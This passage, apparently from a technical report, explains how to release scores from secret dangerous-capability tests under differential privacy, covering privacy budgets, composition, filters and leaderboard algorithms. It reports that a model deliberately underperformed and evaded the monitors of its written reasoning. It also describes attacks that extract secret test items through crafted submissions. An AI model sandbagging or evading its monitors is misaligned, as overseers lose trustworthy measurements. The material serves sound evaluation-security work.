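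These intervals treat the items as independent. If the topics are a sample from a wider field, the success-rate intervals are too narrow, and four topics are too few to estimate the correction from the test's own results. Qiu resampled whole repositories on sets of 40 SWE-bench tasks, with ten tasks from each of four repositories, the same layout as the running example. The 95% intervals contained the true score only 82% of the time. Coverage was close to 95% when Qiu instead estimated the correlation from other models' results and widened the ordinary interval to match. A test owner could do the same with results from models it had tested earlier, provided that it kept those results secret or counted them against the privacy budget.

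### Claiming that a capability is absent

A score below a threshold may not be enough for an agreement, because a developer or regulator may want to state that a model cannot do something, or can do it so rarely that it does not matter. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat this as a one-sided statistical test. The evaluator chooses a worrying success rate, p₀, and calculates the probability of the observed result, or a lower one, if the model's true rate were p₀. If that probability is below 5%, the evaluator may conclude that the true rate is below p₀. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of a missing capability had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

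The 40-item test shows why this happens. Suppose p₀ is 50%, to match the danger line. A model whose true rate is 50% would get 17 or fewer correct 21% of the time, so a score of 17, though below the line, does not show that the model's general success rate is also below it. A score of 14 or lower would show that. With noise at an epsilon of 1, the released score would have to be 14.3 or lower, which is nearly the same cutoff as without noise. At an epsilon of 0.2, it would have to be 7.5 or lower.

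A model that scores zero on 40 items may still succeed on about one attempt in 14. If its success rate is p, it fails all 40 with probability (1 − p)^40, which is 5% when p is 7.2%. The 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is therefore 7.2%, and getting that limit below 1% would take 299 items without a success.

Noise raises the limit by an amount that a reader can calculate. If the exact count is k, the released score is zero or lower with probability ½e^(−εk). Averaging over the counts that a model with success rate p might get, the probability becomes

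½ × (1 − p(1 − e^(−ε)))^n.

When a 40-item test has a released score of exactly zero, the upper limit on the model's success rate is the rate at which a score that low has a 5% chance. This limit is 8.8% at an epsilon of 1 and 31% at an epsilon of 0.2. Without noise it would be 7.2%, so a single release at an epsilon of 1 weakens the claim only slightly. The noise can also raise the score. If a model with no successes gets a released score of 1 at an epsilon of 1, the limit rises to about 12%.

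When a report makes claims about several capabilities, each claim needs a stricter standard, since every extra claim is another chance to be wrong. The simplest adjustment that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi discuss, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5% chance of error by the number of claims. Exact scores of zero out of ten on all four topics would then show only that the success rate on each topic is below 35%.

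They also describe a sequential test that examines results as they arrive and stops once the evidence is strong enough. When the capability is absent, it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. That saving would be attractive at hundreds of dollars a task, but the test is hard to combine with a private release. The stopping point depends on the secret items, so a model owner who can see how long the enclave ran, or how many prompts its model received, learns something about them that the noise added to the score does not hide. Basing the verdict on the exact running count would also break the privacy guarantee, as applying a pass mark to the exact score does.

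Rare harms are much harder to rule out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares the hypothesis that a model causes harm on one prompt in 1,000 with the hypothesis that it does so on one in 2,000. If 520 prompts produce no harm, the odds in favour of the higher rate fall only to 0.77 times their starting value. By the same formula, cutting those odds by a factor of 20 would take about 6,000 harmless responses, which a set of a few dozen items cannot provide, whether or not noise is added to the score.

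All these limits apply to the model as the evaluator ran it. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound on capability, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more. A model may also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI's researchers set up adversarial tests in which GPT-6 Astra did so, the model was able to evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning.

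## Keeping a privacy budget across repeated submissions

At an epsilon of 1, a noisy score from the 40-item test usually leaves the exact count uncertain by an item or two. The model owner can remove most of that uncertainty by submitting the same model repeatedly and averaging the scores. Each release adds a new random number to the same exact count of 17, so the errors tend to cancel. The standard deviation of the average is 1.4 items divided by the square root of the number of releases. After 32 releases it is 0.25 items, and rounding the average to the nearest whole number gives the exact count about 95% of the time.

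Adding the same hidden random number to every score would be worse, because the owner could cancel the noise by subtracting one model's score from another's. The coronavirus comparison would again show a drop of exactly three items. The enclave can safely return its stored result when someone resubmits an identical model, since that is only post-processing. But if the owner changed even one unimportant weight, the enclave would treat the result as a new model.

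The test owner therefore has to fix a total in advance, the privacy budget, and charge every release about the same items against it.

### Adding up epsilon

The simplest accounting rule is basic composition, which adds the epsilons. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives a short proof. Suppose the enclave draws the noise for each of k submissions independently, and submission j has an epsilon of ε_j. The probability of a whole series of released scores is then the product of the separate probabilities. For two neighbouring tests D and D′,

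Pr[all k scores | D] / Pr[all k scores | D′] ≤ e^(ε₁) × e^(ε₂) × … × e^(ε_k) = e^(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k).

If a total epsilon of 1 is split equally across five submissions, each gets 0.2, and the Laplace noise on each count has a scale of 5 items. With twenty submissions, each gets 0.05, and the scale rises to 20 items, which is half the length of the test. The error rates in the previous section show that even an epsilon of 0.2 is too small for a useful verdict at a danger line of 20.

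The test owner could divide the budget unequally, reserving 0.8 for a final submission and giving 0.05 to each of four earlier ones. The final score would then have a noise scale of 1.25 items, and a model with 17 correct would set off a false alarm 4.5% of the time. The four earlier scores would be nearly useless. However the test owner divides it, a total budget of 1 allows about one score on this test that could support a decision.

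Steinke also shows that no proof can improve on addition if the guarantee has to hold for every possible result. Suppose all five of the owner's models solve item 23 and would fail its replacement. If all five random numbers are positive, the five scores together are exactly e times as likely under the real test as under its neighbour, which uses up the whole budget of 1. The chance of this is 1 in 32. With twenty submissions, the chance that all the random numbers are positive is about one in a million.

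### What a small delta buys

If the two sides ignore a one-in-a-million event, they can use a more generous accounting rule. It relies on the privacy loss of a result, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under two neighbouring tests. The loss from a release at ε lies between −ε and ε, and it can be negative because some results are more likely under the wrong test than under the true one.

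Steinke shows that the average loss from one release is at most ε²/2 and its variance is at most ε². Over k releases, the total loss therefore has an average of at most kε²/2 and a standard deviation of at most ε√k, while the worst case is kε. When k is large, a total near the worst case is very unlikely. Advanced composition turns this into a guarantee with a small failure probability delta:

ε_total = ½ × (ε₁² + … + ε_k²) + √(2 ln(1/δ) × (ε₁² + … + ε_k²)).

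For five submissions at 0.2 each and a delta of one in 100,000, this formula gives a total of 2.25, which is worse than the total of 1 from addition. Five releases are too few for the losses to cancel reliably, and a one-in-32 chance of no cancellation is far too high to ignore at that delta. If the total is fixed at 1, advanced composition allows less noise than addition only with 25 or more submissions.

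Zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, is a version of the guarantee that makes such calculations easier. It replaces epsilon with a parameter ρ (rho), which limits how often large losses Z can occur:

average of e^(tZ) ≤ e^(t(t+1)ρ), for every t ≥ 0.

The rhos of successive releases add up. A count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has a rho of 1/(2σ²), and a release with an ordinary epsilon of ε has a rho of at most ε²/2. To convert a total rho back into an epsilon and a delta, the test owner can use

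ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)).

A total epsilon of 1 with a delta of one in 100,000 corresponds to a rho of 0.0208. Dividing that rho equally among k submissions means adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4.9√k items to each score.

This conversion is simple but wastes some of the budget. Gaussian noise also has an exact rule, under which k releases with standard deviation σ reveal as much as one release with standard deviation σ/√k. The single-release formula from the section on calculating noise then gives a standard deviation of 3.73√k items per release. The table compares the options for a total epsilon of 1, with a delta of one in 100,000 for the Gaussian columns. All noise figures are in items.

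| Submissions | Epsilon each, by addition | Laplace scale | Laplace standard deviation | Gaussian, exact | Gaussian, simple conversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 7 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 13.0 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 12 | 17.0 | 12.9 | 17.0 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 20 | 28.3 | 16.7 | 21.9 |

With exact calibration, Gaussian noise becomes smaller than Laplace noise at seven submissions. With the simple conversion, the two are equal at 12 and Gaussian noise is smaller from 13. For the five planned submissions, the test owner should therefore use Laplace or whole-number noise, add up the epsilons and do without a delta. At twenty submissions, Gaussian noise is clearly better, but an error of 17 items is still far too large for a 40-item test.

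Loose formulas can make the released scores much less accurate. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) proves that a Gaussian variance of 8k × ln(e + ε/δ)/ε² is enough for k counts. For five submissions, that means a standard deviation of 21.5 items, more than two and a half times the exact figure. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) notes that constant factors in these theorems matter a great deal in practice.

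Numerical accountants are programs that avoid such formulas. They combine the probability distributions of the privacy loss from each release with a fast Fourier transform, then use the result to compute delta for any epsilon. They help most with many releases. For twenty submissions with Laplace noise, exact accounting reduces the noise scale from 20 items to about 16. For five, it reduces the scale by less than 0.1%, because the worst-case loss, which has a one-in-32 chance of occurring, still largely determines the scale.

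### Choosing the next submission after seeing the last score

A developer will normally change its model in response to a score, so the second submission depends on the first result. Basic composition, advanced composition and zCDP all allow for this. Each new release satisfies its own privacy bound whatever the earlier scores were, and the bounds combine as before.

The two sides may also want to change epsilon as they go. Suppose the first submission uses 0.2 and its released score is 12. The model owner then cancels two of the other four submissions, and the two sides agree to use the remaining 0.8 on the last two scores, at 0.4 each, which halves the noise scale to 2.5 items. Most composition theorems do not cover this, because they assume that the parties fixed every epsilon at the start.

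*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) defines two tools for this situation. A privacy filter starts with a fixed budget and stops the releases before they exceed it. A privacy odometer keeps a running upper bound on what the releases have used so far, without a limit set in advance. The paper also proves that adding up the epsilons is valid for both, even when each epsilon depends on earlier results. In the running example, the filter only has to refuse any submission that would take the sum above 1.

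An odometer suits an open-ended project, but it gives the test owner a weaker guarantee than a filter. Rogers and colleagues give the example of a program that keeps asking questions until an answer passes a threshold. Similarly, a model owner might resubmit until the released score drops below 20. Nobody can know beforehand how many submissions that will take, so the total epsilon can't be stated in advance. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) also notes that a filter, unlike an odometer, guarantees its bound in advance. A filter is the better choice for secret items because an odometer shows a high privacy loss only after it has occurred.

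The test owner may base the epsilon for the next submission on released scores, but not on exact ones. If the owner saw an exact count of 19 and granted a larger epsilon because the count was close to the threshold, the size of that epsilon would reveal this, and the noise in the next score would not hide it.

Adaptive choices need more care when the privacy guarantee includes a delta. Rogers and colleagues showed that the advanced composition formula does not always give a valid bound when the parties choose epsilons as they go. In *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022) later built a valid filter with essentially the same formula. The parties fix the target epsilon and delta in advance, and the filter stops before the next release would push the formula above the target epsilon. The paper also shows that a filter can add up rhos. With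 a target epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in 100,000, either filter would allow only one Laplace release at epsilon 0.2, whereas adding up the epsilons allows five.

*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains a less obvious way that exact numerical accounting fails. Suppose the model owner can choose between two kinds of release for its second submission. One usually leaks a moderate amount, and the other rarely leaks but leaks a lot when it does. Exact accounting may show that either choice, combined with the first release, stays within the budget, but each calculation averages over everything the first release might have shown. An owner who has seen the first result can pick whichever release does more damage given that result, and this strategy may exceed the budget even though each fixed sequence stays within it. *f-Differential Privacy Filters*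 (2026) also finds that filters based on exact accounting are not valid in general.

Regehr and colleagues bound the overrun for an interaction of up to k symmetric releases (where the two tests are equally hard to tell apart in either direction). The true guarantee is worse than the intended one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of k. They don't specify the constant in this bound, so a test owner can't use it to set the noise.

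They also give a fix that tracks the remaining budget rather than the amount spent. After each release, the filter sets the remaining budget to the largest Gaussian guarantee that, together with that release, still fits within the previous budget. In the long run, this permits about 57% more small, pure-epsilon releases than the older Gaussian filter, but the gain is irrelevant for five submissions.

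Three methods stay exact when the parties choose epsilons and noise distributions as they go: adding epsilons, adding rhos, and tracking Gaussian noise by its exact rule. A test owner who wants to use a general numerical accountant should fix every epsilon and noise distribution in advance.

### Topic scores, reruns and appeals

The privacy budget has to cover every number that leaves the enclave, including topic breakdowns and scores from a second run, even if the model owner regards them as part of the same submission.

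Releasing the scores on four fixed topics uses no more of the privacy budget than releasing one total. Releasing the total as well uses more, since each item then affects two of the five numbers. If a submission has a budget of 0.2, the total and the breakdown can get 0.1 each. Alternatively, the breakdown can get the full 0.2, and the two sides can add up the four noisy topic scores without using any more of the budget. That sum would have a standard deviation of 14 items, compared with 7 for a total released alone at 0.2. The model owner should decide before the run which scores it needs.

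Releasing a score from a rerun uses as much of the privacy budget as releasing a score for a new model. If a model's answers vary, the enclave can run the model ten times, average the results for each item and release one noisy score, which uses no more of the budget than releasing a score from a single run. Releasing a separate score for each of the ten runs would use ten times as much.

An appeal creates a second problem because it is a rerun that happens only when the model owner dislikes the first result. Suppose a model gets 21 answers correct, one above the danger line of 20, and each release has an epsilon of 0.2. Its released score falls below 20, and so passes, about 41% of the time. If the owner may appeal once and a pass on appeal overrides the first failure, the model's chance of passing rises to 65%. With five attempts, it rises to 93%. The agreement should set aside part of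 the budget for appeals and base the final decision on both scores, for example on their average, which uses no extra privacy budget to compute.

Some disputes need no new release because the parties can check the code, the software's fingerprint or the arithmetic applied to a released score without going back to the test items. But if they dispute how the evaluator graded one item, any answer that reaches the model owner is a new release about that item, and an exact answer would break the privacy guarantee for it.

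Visible actions also count if they depend on exact results, as when the regulator refuses a licence because the exact score is 20. A filter's refusal to accept another submission reveals nothing more about the results if it depends only on epsilons that both sides already know.

### One budget for owners who compare scores

The guarantee concerns what a reader can learn from all the scores they hold, regardless of who submitted the models. Suppose four companies each have a separate epsilon budget of 1 on the same items and then share their results. Their combined releases have a total epsilon of 4. For someone starting from even odds on the bet about item 23, the highest possible confidence rises from 73% to 98%.

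One party can learn several submitters' scores without any collusion. Companies publish scores in model documentation, staff change employers, and a government may see the results of every developer in its country. Subsidiaries and contractors can also submit models under different names. The test owner should treat all submitters as one reader unless it has good reason to think their results will stay separate.

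Four owners with five submissions each would need the twenty-submission budget, with an epsilon of 0.05 per score. The test owner would also need a quota for each company, so that one could not use up the common budget and leave its rivals with no valid test. Separate budgets make more sense for two hostile states that would not share results with each other, but the agreement should state that the guarantee assumes they don't share results, and give the combined epsilon in case they do. Testing the owners on different items would also reduce the shared privacy loss, and the next section covers this.

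Regehr and colleagues cite proofs that running several private interactions at the same time uses no more of the privacy budget than running them one after another, so the companies need not take turns. The enclave must still deduct each submission's privacy loss from the budget before it releases the score. If two enclaves both read a remaining budget of 0.2 and each released a score at 0.2, together they would exceed the budget.

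Cummings and colleagues list tracking a budget across many uses, possibly with different units of protection, as an open problem in building such systems. A test owner could face this problem if one agreement protected single items and another protected whole topics. It is safest to keep the record per item and convert to topics afterwards, so that an item-level total of 1 becomes 10 for a ten-item topic.

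### The closest published case

In *Benchmarking Fraud Detectors on Private Graph Data*, Goldberg, Fanti and colleagues (2025) divided epsilon among systems that outsiders had submitted to a private benchmark. They considered an organisation that holds private records of who dealt with whom and invites software vendors to submit fraud detectors. The organisation runs each detector on its records and publishes an accuracy score.

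They first showed that exact scores can reveal private data in this setting. A malicious vendor could submit a program that detects fraud properly if a particular private link exists and guesses at random otherwise. A high score would then confirm the link. They simulated a similar attack on a face recognition benchmark run by NIST, using public photographs of celebrities. The submitted program identified 98 of 100 people whose photographs were in the secret gallery, with no false matches. NIST has since taken steps to make the attack harder. The virology-only model described earlier works in much the same way.

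The experiments tested total epsilons of 5 and 2 for protecting the records. For a leaderboard of ten detectors, each score got a tenth of the total, 0.5 or 0.2. The four datasets covered Yelp reviewers, Amazon reviewers, scientific peer reviewers and Bitcoin transactions, and each had between 2,483 and 11,944 entries. The accuracy measure was the AUC, here the chance that a detector rates a random fraudster as more suspicious than a random honest participant.

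The detectors used links between people, so changing one person's links can affect every other person's fraud rating. The AUC could in principle move across its whole range from 0 to 1, and the noise would have to be large enough to hide a change of that size. With ordinary tables, the budget would have been ample. Changing one of the roughly 9,800 honest reviewers in the Yelp data would then alter the AUC by at most 1/9,800, so even at an epsilon of 0.2 the noise would have a scale of only 0.05 percentage points.

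Goldberg and colleagues tried two ways around this. One, subsample-and-aggregate, splits the honest participants into separate groups, scores the detector on each group and adds noise to the average. With 20 groups, one person can change the average by at most 1/20. At an epsilon of 0.2 per detector, the noise then has a scale of 25 percentage points, while the detectors' true scores on the Yelp data ranged from 34% to 73%. Splitting also cut many of the links the detectors relied on, so the scores were often badly wrong even without the noise.

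The other approach uses the whole budget once, to create an artificial dataset that resembles the real one, and then tests any number of detectors on it without using any more. The simplest artificial datasets needed little noise but lost much of the original structure. More detailed ones needed so much noise that it destroyed the structure they were meant to keep. At an epsilon of 5, noise changed the number of links in the Yelp data by about 1%, but in the sparse Bitcoin data the average error was 17.6 times the true number.

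They concluded that current methods do not give useful results under differential privacy on data of this kind. There were exceptions, such as splitting the Bitcoin data, which worked well for picking the best detector at a total epsilon of 5. Splitting did worse at scoring all ten detectors, because each score got only a tenth of the budget. Releasing only the best detector's name avoids that division, and the next section considers whether a test owner could do something similar.

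A 40-item capability test is easier to release privately than the graph data, since replacing one item changes its average score by at most 1/40 and grading the items separately distorts nothing. At an epsilon of 0.2, its noise scale is 12.5 points, half that of the 20-group split. It is much harder to release privately than the large tables, where noise at the same epsilon would hardly matter. The study is therefore weak evidence about how a capability test would perform, but it does show that dividing one budget among ten submissions to a benchmark adds noise to each result.

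### When the budget runs out

Once the releases have used the agreed total, the test owner can retire the items, write new ones or stop releasing results.

The test owner can publish harmless retired items as practice material and keep hazardous ones for its own research, provided that the results don't reach the model owner. Retiring an item does not make it public, and the limit on what the model owner has learned still holds.

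New items get a new privacy budget only if they contain new secrets. If the evaluator rewords an old question about a software flaw, the old scores may already have revealed something about that flaw, so the privacy loss recorded for the old version should count against the new version's budget. Items written independently about a different flaw can start with a full budget.

Writing new items is expensive, but it may be a better use of money than continuing to reuse an old test. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) compared noisy reuse of one dataset with giving each analysis its own fresh portion, though it studied false findings from reused data rather than secrecy. The proven bounds for noisy reuse beat fresh portions only when the dataset was large and there were many rounds, and a test with 40 items and five submissions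 meets neither condition.

Stopping means the last released score stands until a new test is ready. The test owner should say so in advance, because developers with new models will press for one more release. Instead of stopping, the owner could halve epsilon with each release, starting at 0.5, so that the total never reaches 1. But the fifth score would then have a noise scale of 32 items, which is too much for the score to be useful on a small test.

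Resetting the budget every year voids the original guarantee if the test owner keeps the same items, because model owners still have the earlier scores. A model owner who receives five scores a year, with a total epsilon of 1 each year, can combine all fifteen after three years, for a total epsilon of 3. After ten years the total is 10, which guarantees a single item almost no protection. "An epsilon of 1 per year" may accurately describe each year's releases, but the guarantee for an item that stays in use depends on the total over all those years.

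A yearly budget is sound if the test owner replaces all the items every year. The owner could also decide that keeping an item secret matters less over time, for example because everyone has patched the software flaw behind it, and accept a higher total privacy loss for that item. The owner should then publish the higher total. The owner has to keep the record of privacy loss for as long as the items are in use. A later section covers how to protect this record from a restart or a dishonest operator.

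## Getting more accuracy from the same items

When five submissions to a 40-item test share a total epsilon of 1, the noise scale for each score is 5 items, or 12.5 percentage points. A test owner who needs more accuracy can write more items or arrange the releases so that each one reveals less.

### A larger bank

Suppose the test owner writes 160 more items, which gives it a bank of 200. It could run every model on all 200 at an epsilon of 0.2. Or it could split the bank into five batches of 40 and use a fresh batch for each submission at an epsilon of 1, because each item then affects only one score. The scale of the noise is the same:

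1/(200 × 0.2) = 1/(40 × 1) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

The two designs always add the same amount of noise. If N items serve k submissions and each item is used for r of them, a batch has rN/k items and each score gets an epsilon of ε/r. The r cancels, so the noise scale is k/(Nε). Using more items or scoring fewer submissions reduces the noise, but dividing the same items differently does not.

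The test owner has to assign items to batches without looking at any results. If it balanced the batches by measured difficulty, replacing one item could move others to different batches and change several scores. Spreading related items over different batches doesn't lower their combined epsilon, which is still 3 for three items from one source.

The designs also differ in sampling error. If the two sides treat the whole bank as the standard, with a danger line of 100 out of 200, a run on all 200 items has no sampling error. A batch of 40 would miss the bank score by a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, twice that of the noise. Fresh batches make it even harder to compare two models, because one may have had easier items. This equally hinders a developer checking whether a change made the model safer and an attacker making the coronavirus comparison.

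Fresh batches have an advantage when the model owner adapts its models to earlier scores, because luck on one batch doesn't carry over to the next. With a reused bank, noise gives some protection against this. Dwork and colleagues prove that if everything the owner saw beforehand had a total epsilon of at most τ, the next model's average score on n items overstates its general ability by τ or more with a probability of at most 3e^(−τ²n). To guarantee an overstatement below 10 points with 95% confidence, the theorem therefore requires a total epsilon of at most 0.1 and about 410 items. At a total epsilon of 1, τ is 100 points, so the theorem gives no useful bound. The lack of a bound probably matters little with five submissions, since the routing attacker gained less than two items even from exact scores.

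Fresh batches also limit the damage if someone breaches an enclave. Suppose each submission carries a 2% risk of a breach that exposes every item loaded. Over five submissions, loading all 200 items each time gives a 9.6% chance of losing the whole bank. The expected loss is 19 items, compared with 4 if each submission loads only one fresh batch. Running the full bank five times also takes 1,000 attempts at items instead of 200, which adds $240,000 at $300 per attempt.

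### Secret random subsets

The test owner could instead draw 40 of the 200 items at random for each submission and keep the draw secret. An item that took no part in a submission can't leak from it, and the model owner doesn't know which items took part. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, give the resulting guarantee. If the release has an epsilon of ε for the m items drawn, then for the full bank of N items it has a smaller epsilon, ε′, where

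e^(ε′) = 1 + (m/N) × (e^ε − 1).

To derive the formula, let q be the chance that the draw includes item 23, here 1/5. Let a be the probability of some result when the draw includes the item, b the same probability after someone replaces the item, and c the probability when the draw leaves it out. The overall probability of the result is (1 − q)c + qa with the original bank and (1 − q)c + qb with the changed one. Differential privacy on the subset means that a is at most e^ε times the smaller of b and c. The first total therefore exceeds the second by at most q(e^ε − 1) times the smaller of b and c, and the second total is at least as large as the smaller of b and c. Dividing by the second total gives the formula.

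For five submissions with a total epsilon of 1, each ε′ is 0.2. Solving for ε gives ln(1 + 5 × (e^0.2 − 1)), or about 0.745. The noise scale is then 1/(40 × 0.745), or about 3.4 points, which is worse than the 2.5 points from the other designs. A smaller sample always needs at least as much noise as the full bank at the same ε′, because the permitted ε grows by a smaller factor than the sample shrinks.

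| Design for five submissions | Epsilon on the items used | Noise scale, in points | Sampling error at p = 0.5, in points | Attempts at items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 items, reused | 0.2 | 12.5 | 7.9 | 200 |
| 200 items, all used each time | 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1,000 |
| 200 items, a fresh batch of 40 each time | 1 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 200 |
| 200 items, a secret draw of 40 each time | 0.745 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 200 |

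Secret draws suit a test owner who can't afford to run all 200 items on each submission and doesn't know how many submissions will come, since fresh batches run out after five submissions. The draws have to stay secret permanently, because a log or itemised bill showing which items ran would raise the epsilon for those items from 0.2 to 0.745. The test owner could make the draw itself and load only 40 items into the enclave, but the model owner would then have to trust that the draw was random.

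Assigning the fresh batches in secret would combine the two ideas, but it has drawbacks. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) credits Feldman and Shenfeld with one such scheme, called random allocation, in which each item takes part in a fixed number of rounds chosen at random. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) reports that recent analyses put its privacy close to that of independent random draws at the same rate. But each item's round is drawn separately, so batch sizes would vary, with a mean of 40 items and a standard deviation of nearly 6. Shuffling the bank into five equal batches avoids this variation, but nobody yet has a tight privacy calculation for shuffling.

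Five rounds are also too few for random allocation to help much. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) explains that ordinary composition adds privacy losses, whereas random allocation adds likelihood ratios. An item used once in five rounds is therefore protected by a kind of averaging over the five results, which fails when all five happen to shift the evidence about the item in the same direction. Without a delta, the test owner should still claim an epsilon of 1 and treat the secrecy of the assignment as extra protection beyond that claim.

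### Reporting only when a model crosses the line

If the test owner expects most models to stay below the danger line, it can try to avoid paying for the uneventful results. The sparse vector technique does this. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, compare several versions, and the standard one for a single alarm works as follows on a count of solved items:

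1. The enclave adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the danger line, once, and keeps the result secret.
2. For each submission, it adds fresh Laplace noise of scale 4/ε to the exact count.
3. If the noisy count is below the noisy line, it reports "below" and waits for the next submission.
4. The first time a noisy count reaches the noisy line, it reports "above" and stops for good.

The whole run is ε-differentially private, however many times the enclave reports "below". Suppose replacing one item raises every model's count by 1. Raising the secret threshold by 1 would then produce exactly the same "below" reports. The noise on the threshold masks that shift, which uses ε/2 of the privacy budget once for all the "below" reports together. The single "above" report uses the other ε/2.

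The drawback is the size of the noise. Roth (2011), in *The Sparse Vector Technique*, shows how to bound the error by asking how large the noise on the line and the largest of k noises on the counts are likely to be. With the scales above and a failure probability of β, the bound is

α = (8/ε) × (ln k + ln(2/β)).

For 20 submissions, an epsilon of 1 and a 5% chance of failure, α is about 53 items. The technique therefore guarantees only that a model reported as "below" solved at most 73 items, which doesn't rule out any score on a 40-item test.

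That bound is pessimistic, but the actual error rates are poor too. If each of the 20 models truly solves 17 items, the chance of at least one false alarm is 96%. For five such models it is 72%, compared with 80% if the test owner released five noisy counts at 0.2 each. A false alarm also ends the procedure, and this has a 28% chance of happening on the first submission. The error in items doesn't depend on the length of the test, so it is a smaller percentage of a longer test. On about 710 items, the 53-item bound for 20 submissions would be 7.5 percentage points.

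The technique is also easy to get wrong. Of the six published versions that Lyu and colleagues examined, only two satisfy their stated epsilon. Another has a true epsilon 1.75 times the stated value if it allows one alarm, and 75 times if it allows 50. The other three, including one in Roth's lecture notes, satisfy no finite epsilon. Roth's version releases the noisy count that crossed the secret line instead of the word "above". That number puts an upper limit on the line, and the privacy of all the earlier "below" reports depends on the line staying secret. *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (2018) describes a tool for catching such mistakes, which its developers tried on a correct implementation and on the main faulty ones. A test owner could run a similar check before using the technique.

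Reviewing submissions by hand and refusing suspicious ones is no substitute for differential privacy. Dwork and Roth (2014) point out in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that a refusal can itself reveal information, and that it may be computationally infeasible to detect every pair of queries that amounts to a differencing attack.

### Submitting several models together

If the model owner can submit all five models at once, the test owner can do much better by releasing only one noisy number for the highest count. Replacing an item changes each count by at most 1, so it also changes the highest by at most 1. Allouah and Duchi use the same fact for best-so-far scores. The test owner can therefore use the whole epsilon of 1 on this number, with a noise scale of one item. If the best model truly solves 17, the chance of a false alarm is 2.5%. However, the model owner can't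 use one model's score to revise another, and an alarm doesn't identify which model caused it.

The enclave can instead name the most capable model using the exponential mechanism, which picks each model with a probability proportional to e^(ε × count/2). As with naming only the best fraud detector in Goldberg and colleagues' benchmark, this doesn't divide the privacy budget among the models. Lyu and colleagues recommend the exponential mechanism over the sparse vector technique whenever all the questions are known in advance. It is reliable only when one model has a clear lead. At an epsilon of 1, it picks a model with 17 correct answers about 83% of the time against four rivals with 11 each, but only 53% of the time against four rivals with 14 each.

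### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, assumes that the model owner already has a score from practice items and wants to know whether the score on the secret test is similar. For each submission, the enclave checks whether the two scores differ by more than a noisy threshold. If they don't, it returns the practice score, so the owner learns only that the two are close. If they do, it returns the secret score with fresh noise added and draws new noise for the threshold. It stops after B such corrections.

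The algorithm is differentially private, with an epsilon of 2B/(σn) for n secret items, B corrections and a noise setting of σ. For 40 items, one correction and an epsilon of 1, σ must be 5 percentage points. The noise then has a scale of 10 points on the threshold and 20 points on each comparison. With the 4-point threshold the researchers used in their experiment, the enclave would report a disagreement on the first submission 43% of the time even if the two scores were identical.

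That experiment had 10,000 secret data points. The researchers generated random labels that no method could predict with more than 50% accuracy, chose 500 variables that seemed to predict them, and used the holdout set to check both the variables and the final classifier. An ordinary holdout reported over 63% accuracy, while Thresholdout gave a valid estimate. The researchers used much less noise than their theorem requires, and they say the theorem's settings are not meant for direct use. The theorem requires about 1.1 million items to keep 20 answers within 10 points with 95% confidence, allowing one correction.

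With a dangerous-capability test, the practice items might also reveal what the secret test covers, because they would have to match the secret items closely in difficulty. If they didn't, every submission would use up a correction.

### The Ladder and the Frontier Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions in which only the best score matters. It compares each submission with the best score so far. If the new score is better by more than a margin η, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the old score stays. An entrant can set a new record only about 1/η times, so the leaderboard can't reveal much, and the best score it shows stays close to the true best. The error is at most proportional to the cube root of (log k)/n for k submissions.

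The Ladder adds no noise, so it isn't differentially private. Replacing one item can change whether a new record appears. The Ladder also doesn't prevent the coronavirus comparison, because the owner only has to submit the weakened copy first and the full model second, and the leaderboard would then show both scores.

Its accuracy guarantee also needs far more than 40 items. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simplifies the algorithm and gives a rule of thumb of 1,000 items for a precision of 10 points and a million for 1 point. The rule omits a logarithmic factor from the underlying theorem, which requires about 8,100 items for a precision of 10 points, given five submissions and a 5% chance of failure. With 40 items under the same conditions, the theorem guarantees a precision of only 77 points. Zheng also shows that the protection depends on who controls the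 accounts. The error bound grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, and an entrant who opens a new account for every submission is effectively using an ordinary leaderboard.

The Frontier Ladder, which Allouah and Duchi introduced in 2026, handles tests with several scores, such as four topics that users may weight as they like. It keeps a set of past results and processes each new model in this order:

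1. It computes the model's score on every topic.
2. It finds the weighting of topics under which the model improves most on the results it has kept.
3. It uses sparse vector to test whether that improvement exceeds a margin.
4. If so, it adds Gaussian noise to all the topic scores and keeps them. If not, it discards them.
5. It answers the user's question about the best model so far from the results it has kept.

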